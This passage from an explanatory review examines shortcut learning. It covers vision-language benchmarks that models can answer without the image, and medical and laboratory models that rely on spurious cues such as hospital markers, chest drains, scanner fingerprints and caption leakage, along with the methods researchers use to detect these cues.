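| VSI-Bench (room layouts in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench (objects and depth in photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |

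The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates, which leaves regular patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42.

On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the picture, but Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing from training on the other questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without pictures comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. Larger language models also score higher on MMMU without pictures, but not on VSI-Bench, which supports this conclusion. A stronger model might still find patterns in MMMU that Qwen2-7B missed.

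To revise VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question. The filters removed questions whose answers were easy to guess from the statistics, 2,768 of the 5,130 in total. They then tested a video model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions from the same templates. Without the video, its score fell from 44.7 on the original benchmark to 32.0 on the revised one. With the video, it fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

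The filters targeted guessable questions, so a lower blind score was to be expected. The gap between the two scores, which is more informative, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatic removal based on bias scores widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7. Shortcuts remain in the revised version, since fine-tuning still raised the model's blind score on it by 11.7 points. The revision also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another.

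### Luck, refusals and the wording of the prompt

Newer models also do well without pictures. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Without the pictures or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described images they had not been given.

Part of the accuracy a model keeps without the pictures comes from guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that gets 70% right with the picture and guesses at random without it keeps 71% of its accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with the pictures and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing among four options from both scores lowers that share to about 45%, which is still considerable.

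Lucky guesses also affect their remedy, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the picture. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so the procedure would delete more than half of a benchmark that had no shortcuts.

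*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models would score the same on an MMStar question with and without the picture just by chance. Three models had the same average accuracy with and without the picture on 20.2% of the questions, and on more than half of these, all three were wrong both times. When the researchers shuffled the no-picture results among the questions, 17.0% still matched. Only the remaining 3.2 points are evidence that some questions don't need the picture.

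Blind scores can also be too low. In the same study, GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions without a picture, compared with 10.3% with one. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the prompt said the picture was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing picture. A designer who uses only prompts that ask for a guess may miss some of the clues.

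### Medical questions without the picture

Medical questions often describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, which are legitimate evidence for a diagnosis. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. (This is not the group that built CounterAnimal.) They tested 13 versions of open models with different parts of the input:

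| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Picture and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Adding the picture to the question and options raised accuracy by less than 9 points. This alone doesn't show that the models used shortcuts, because a doctor could also answer some of these questions from the history. There is more reason to suspect shortcuts in the options. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the options and the name of the source, without the questions or pictures, and it got 57.8% right on one dataset where guessing would get 20%.

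Wang and colleagues tested whether models use such clues when they have the full input by editing the options while preserving the right answer. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing two other kinds of clue lowered it by 3.5 and 4.8 points. After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited wrong options less often. Reliance on length explains this better than a general increase in difficulty does, although the edits may also have made the wrong options more plausible.

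Wang and colleagues also assembled MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Without the picture, accuracy is 5.21% with the question and options, and 12.33% with the options only. Both are well below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, probably because the set, like SpuriVerse, favours questions that models got wrong without the picture. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the text contains no clues. Accuracy with the full input is only 26.59%, but the researchers attributed 29 of 70 sampled errors to problems with the questions or data, so a low score on MedQA-MM doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at interpreting medical images.

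A model trained on a benchmark's own questions can exploit the text much further. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's text clearly reveals many answers. But the leading models scored lower and didn't have this training, so the result doesn't show that they used the same clues.

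### Swapping the picture

Replacing the picture with one from another question avoids the refusals that a missing picture can cause. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried this on a vision-language model whose medical training used only text. On 100 pathology-image questions from PathVQA, the model got 56% right with the correct pictures, 52% with blank ones and 65% with pictures from other questions.

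Zafar and colleagues conclude that the correct pictures disrupted what the model had learned from text, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the shuffled pictures to 5 points in favour of the correct ones, so it includes zero. Shuffled pictures also gave the higher score in only this one of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and the lowest of twelve noisy differences is likely to look worse than it is. On the other three benchmarks, shuffling lowered the same model's accuracy by 14 to 19 points.

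The PathVQA result suggests that the correct pictures helped the model little, if at all. But 46% of its answers changed when the picture did, so the model didn't ignore the pictures. Zafar and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored the picture. That inference is unsafe too, because a question such as "Is the liver normal?" can have the same right answer for two different scans.

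### Shortcuts inside the picture

A test that removes the image can't detect a shortcut in the image, because the shortcut is removed too. On Waterbirds, a model without the images could do no better than always answering "landbird", so the test would miss the background shortcut. It would also miss the shortcuts that models find in hospital X-rays.

Removing the question and keeping the picture can reveal some of these cases. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) ran tests of this kind on benchmarks that measure whether models recognise unanswerable questions. In one benchmark, unanswerable questions were created by blanking out cells in pictures of tables. A classifier that received only the picture could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with over 99% accuracy, presumably by detecting the blank cells. In another benchmark, the clue was in the text, and a text-only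 classifier reached 99.84% on one type of question.

### Separating knowledge, shortcuts and use of the picture

Models can answer some questions correctly without the missing input by using general knowledge. For example, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from the usual size of refrigerators. Even answers from the options alone can involve more than superficial clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), language models answered school science questions from the options alone. They had worked out the hidden question in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and 9% of the cases where they answered wrongly. Answering in these ways is not a fault in the model, but it makes the questions a poor test of whether the model uses the missing input.

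Comparing blind scores before and after training, as Brown and colleagues did, helps to separate prior knowledge from patterns in the benchmark. To test whether a model uses the picture when it has one, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change the picture so that the right answer changes, for example by showing a very short refrigerator when the question asks for its height. A model that still gives the usual height is relying on its expectations, while one that gives the new height is using the picture, though it may have the same knowledge. If the suspected shortcut is inside the picture, the researcher needs matched pairs of images that differ in the cue but have the same right answer.

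A single edit can be ambiguous. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) shows this with videos of a droplet falling past a ruler. The model has to report the droplet's speed, which is proportional to both the distance it moves in pixels and the length each pixel represents, based on the ruler. The table shows how the reported speed should change for three kinds of model.

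| Model | Ruler relabelled to show twice the length | Whole frame enlarged to twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the droplet and the ruler | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Uses the droplet but ignores the ruler | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Always gives the same speed | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Relabelling the ruler can't distinguish the second model from the third, and enlarging the frame can't distinguish the first from the third, but using both edits distinguishes all three. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, for models whose answers follow a power law in each input, identifying how a model uses $n$ inputs takes at least $n$ independent edits, and a larger version of the same edit doesn't count as another. When they tested three vision-language models, they couldn't distinguish any of them from the same model instructed to ignore the video.

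## Cases from medicine and laboratory science

A hospital X-ray can contain clues to the diagnosis that are unrelated to the patient's body. The cases below concern systems meant for medical or scientific work, although most were research models that no hospital had deployed.

### The hospital in the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to detect pneumonia, then tested it on new X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and on X-rays from other hospitals. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a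 random one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals looks excellent on the pooled test, at 0.931. But within each hospital it did about as well as a model trained there alone. The pooled score is high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has

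$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_+ - p_-),$$

where $p_+$ is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and $p_-$ is the share of the other X-rays that do. These shares are about 92% and 20%, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, a check they added only after external review of their analysis.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal markers that technicians often place in the corner of the image helped, but most other regions also contained enough information to identify the hospital.

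To test whether a pneumonia model would use this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the loss in Indiana is uncertain because the data from there included only 39 pneumonia cases.

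In the original experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three models when tested in Indiana. Pooling the data therefore didn't obviously worsen performance on outside patients, but it made the internal score badly misleading.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward patient or an emergency patient, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

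### Chest drains and covered lungs

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the correlation is different there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is often easier to detect on an X-ray than the collapse itself. Zech and colleagues warned that a model could learn to detect the drain, and in 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described collapsed-lung models that relied on it. Such a model may do well at every hospital that uses drains, yet miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Detecting this problem requires recording which X-rays show a drain and testing the model separately on those that don't.

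During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients and often combined them with older collections of uninfected ones, so the source of an X-ray was a strong clue to its label. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that COVID-19 models failed at other hospitals. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a simpler test by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in the X-rays. Some models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on COVID-19 data performed the same, so there must have been enough clues outside the lungs.

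### Flaws in the representation itself

A shortcut can also begin in pretraining, before anyone has chosen a medical task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. To simulate the data available early in the pandemic, they combined X-rays from NIH, all of uninfected patients, with a mixed collection from GitHub. They then trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations.

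The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a test set of 70 infected and 70 uninfected patients. The pictures of all the infected patients and 25 of the uninfected patients came from GitHub, and those of the other 45 uninfected patients came from NIH. A rule that called every GitHub picture infected and every NIH picture uninfected would have been 82.1% accurate. The classifier was right about all the NIH pictures but labeled 10 of the 25 uninfected GitHub patients (40%) as infected. The exact rate is uncertain with so few patients, but a developer who checked only the overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

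To find its source, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which parts of two pictures made their representations similar. If $e_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of picture $x$, they measure similarity as $\sum_k e_k(x)\,e_k(x')$. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network and divides each number among the parts of the picture that produced it. Combining the results for both pictures gives

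$$R = \sum_k \text{LRP}(e_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(e_k(x')),$$

a table of how much each pair of parts contributed to the similarity. In two example pairs of infected patients, the similarity came from written annotations on the X-rays. The method required no information about where the pictures came from, and no particular task. It makes the writing a plausible cause of the false alarms, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not test whether removing PubMedCLIP's response to writing would reduce them.

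They suggest that CLIP emphasises writing because it was trained to match pictures with their captions, and writing in a picture often helps with this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to recognise when altered crops come from the same picture, and a person near the centre is often enough to identify it. On photographs of people with fish, both networks responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

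Every classifier built on such a representation inherits this emphasis, but the emphasis causes errors only if the writing or the people also correlate with the labels in the classifier's training data. Kauffmann and colleagues tested two tasks with such correlations, sorting ImageNet photographs of trucks and of fish by type. They added a logo to every truck picture, and for fish they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

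| Pretraining | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| With class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo barely affected the other three networks, so CLIP's drop is unlikely to come from the pictures being harder in general. The fish result is less clear because the network trained with labels also lost 2 points.

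Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original trucks stayed about the same. Repairing the representation could help every classifier built on it, but it might hurt tasks that require reading.

A similar weakness appeared in factory inspection, where an anomaly detector learns from pictures of flawless products and flags anything unusual. One simple detector, which compares pixels directly and uses no pretraining, missed 4% of defects. After a switch to a better method of shrinking the pictures, it missed 26%, because it had relied partly on fine pixel noise that the new method smoothed away. PatchCore, which uses a pretrained image network, also had its F1 score fall from 0.92 to 0.85. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with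 the share of alarms that are correct. Adding a blurring step at the input reduced the drop in F1 to 0.01 for both detectors.

Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such effects are widespread in learning without labels. But *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it examined, at least in some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues also conclude that the flaws come more from the training method than from the data. Their comparison of CLIP with the other networks can't fully separate the two, because CLIP also learned from different pictures. In Stojnić and colleagues' compression experiment, changing only a correlation in the data made a network more sensitive to a shortcut.

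### Recognising the scanner

A medical scanner can leave traces in its images that people can't see, like the camera traces that general image encoders pick up. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. This technique sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves to map, for example, the oxygen in the blood. They used images of the calves of 295 people, taken with two machines of the same model. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease.

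Broken sensors and electrical noise left visible marks in the images. Bender and colleagues corrected for these marks in several steps, but a network could still identify perfectly which machine took an image, with an AUC of 1.0. With a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres imaged at several wavelengths, it reached 0.98.

To test whether a network trained to detect the disease would use these traces, they varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the machine fully determines the label. With groups of equal size, a phi of 0.5 means that one machine scanned 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people.

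A network trained on data with a correlation (phi) of −0.5 between disease and machine did well when the test data had the same or a stronger correlation, and worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. It tended to classify images from one machine as diseased and images from the other as healthy. Some bias was already evident at a phi of −0.25 or 0.25. With no correlation in the training data, the network treated images from the two machines about equally, even though its early layers still contained information about the machine.

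The disease, with an AUC of about 0.77, was much harder to detect than the machine, and this probably made the model more likely to use the shortcut. Bender and colleagues set the correlation themselves, whereas the pneumonia study uncovered one that had already misled a model. The two machines were different versions of the same machine model, so machines of the same version might differ less.

### A caption that contains part of the answer

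Some medical models use a short description to help outline a lesion in an image. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIPSeg, which adds adapters to frozen, pretrained image and text encoders. Its captions for colonoscopy images describe a polyp as "small", for example, if it covers less than 8% of the image. An earlier group had computed these words from the same reference outlines that are used to score the model.

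Nataraj and colleagues edited the captions one part at a time to measure how much each part mattered. On colonoscopy images and chest X-rays, the words describing the lesion's extent alone gave 84% to 98% of the full caption's improvement over an empty one. Replacing "polyp" with "rock" made no difference, but changing "small" to "large" made the model mark far too much of the image.

The model's designers intended it to follow the caption, so the fault lies mainly in the benchmark. A doctor who wants the model to outline a polyp doesn't yet have an outline from which to compute its size for the caption. The captions also affected what the models learned, since models trained with full captions did worse when they had to work from the picture alone. The best alternative Nataraj and colleagues tried estimates the extent from the picture. On colonoscopy images, it scored 74.59 out of 100 for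 overlap with the reference outline, compared with the published 77.23.

### Noise, molecules and genes

In laboratory science, researchers may also use an accurate model as evidence about nature, so it matters more which features the model uses. Redad Mehdi and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (October 2026). They pretrained one network on ImageNet, and the other on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction patterns. They then gave both the same final training on 250 real patterns.

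Both networks were highly accurate in ordinary tests. But robustness tests and maps of the networks' attention indicated that the first used background texture and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections, the peaks that the crystal structure produces. The second network probably did so because it learned about the peaks from simulations before it was trained on noisy laboratory data. ImageNet pretraining was enough in Lim and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, but it does little to prepare a network for diffraction patterns.

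*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* reports that several neural networks seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins, but later control calculations showed that their predictions depended largely on memorised molecules. Memorisation can produce accurate predictions because similar molecules often bind to related proteins with similar strength. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* describes a comparable failure in programs meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer. The programs had learned to recognise the genes in which such mutations occur, which doesn't help to tell a harmful mutation from a harmless one in the same gene.

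### Searching the data before training

Most of these checks require a trained model. G-AUDIT, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, searches the dataset before a model is trained. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) explains that it ranks recorded attributes, such as scanner type, by two properties. Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model can read the attribute from the input. These properties correspond roughly to predictivity and availability.

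One way to express utility is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label $Y$ from knowing the attribute $A$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the pooled pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, $H(Y)$ is about 0.48 bits, and knowing the hospital lowers it to 0.32. The hospital therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty, and a network can detect it almost perfectly, so it would rank as a serious risk. In the photoacoustic data with no correlation, the machine is just as detectable but has no utility, and the disease model showed no clear bias.

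An earlier version of the G-AUDIT tool, introduced in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible planted cues in a comparison with hundreds of trained models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks in one image dataset. In a set of health records, it rated the doctor's specialty as a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

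The ranking gives developers hypotheses to test, because a high-ranking attribute may be legitimate evidence, or the model may ignore it. The tool can also rank only attributes that someone has recorded. It could flag the hospital in a pneumonia dataset, but not writing on the X-rays unless the records mentioned it.

### How common such failures are

Delzer and Bender write that models of this kind "commonly occur" in medical tasks, and cite Zech and colleagues among others. The published cases show that the failure happens with ordinary data and competent developers, and that standard tests can miss it. But they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because ten published failures might come from twenty models that researchers checked or from a thousand.

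The published cases are almost certainly a biased sample, though the bias could go either way. Researchers tend to investigate datasets that already look suspicious, such as those pooled from hospitals with very different disease rates, and a striking failure is easier to publish than a check that finds no problem. Both tendencies would make shortcuts seem more common than they are. Some medical models do pass such checks. The two pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana, although with 39 cases the test could have missed a real drop.

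Shortcuts go unreported when nobody looks for them. Nataraj and colleagues state that most medical-imaging studies don't test for such cues, and *All I Hear is Noise* reports that systematic checks of clinical speech data remain rare. The known cases also overrepresent shortcuts that are easier to detect, such as those where performance drops at another hospital or the cue is a visible marker. A shortcut that works at every hospital, as a chest drain may, is less likely to be found.

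To estimate how often medical models rely on shortcuts, researchers would need to draw a random sample of models in use, test each for the same list of suspected shortcuts, and publish every result, including negative ones.
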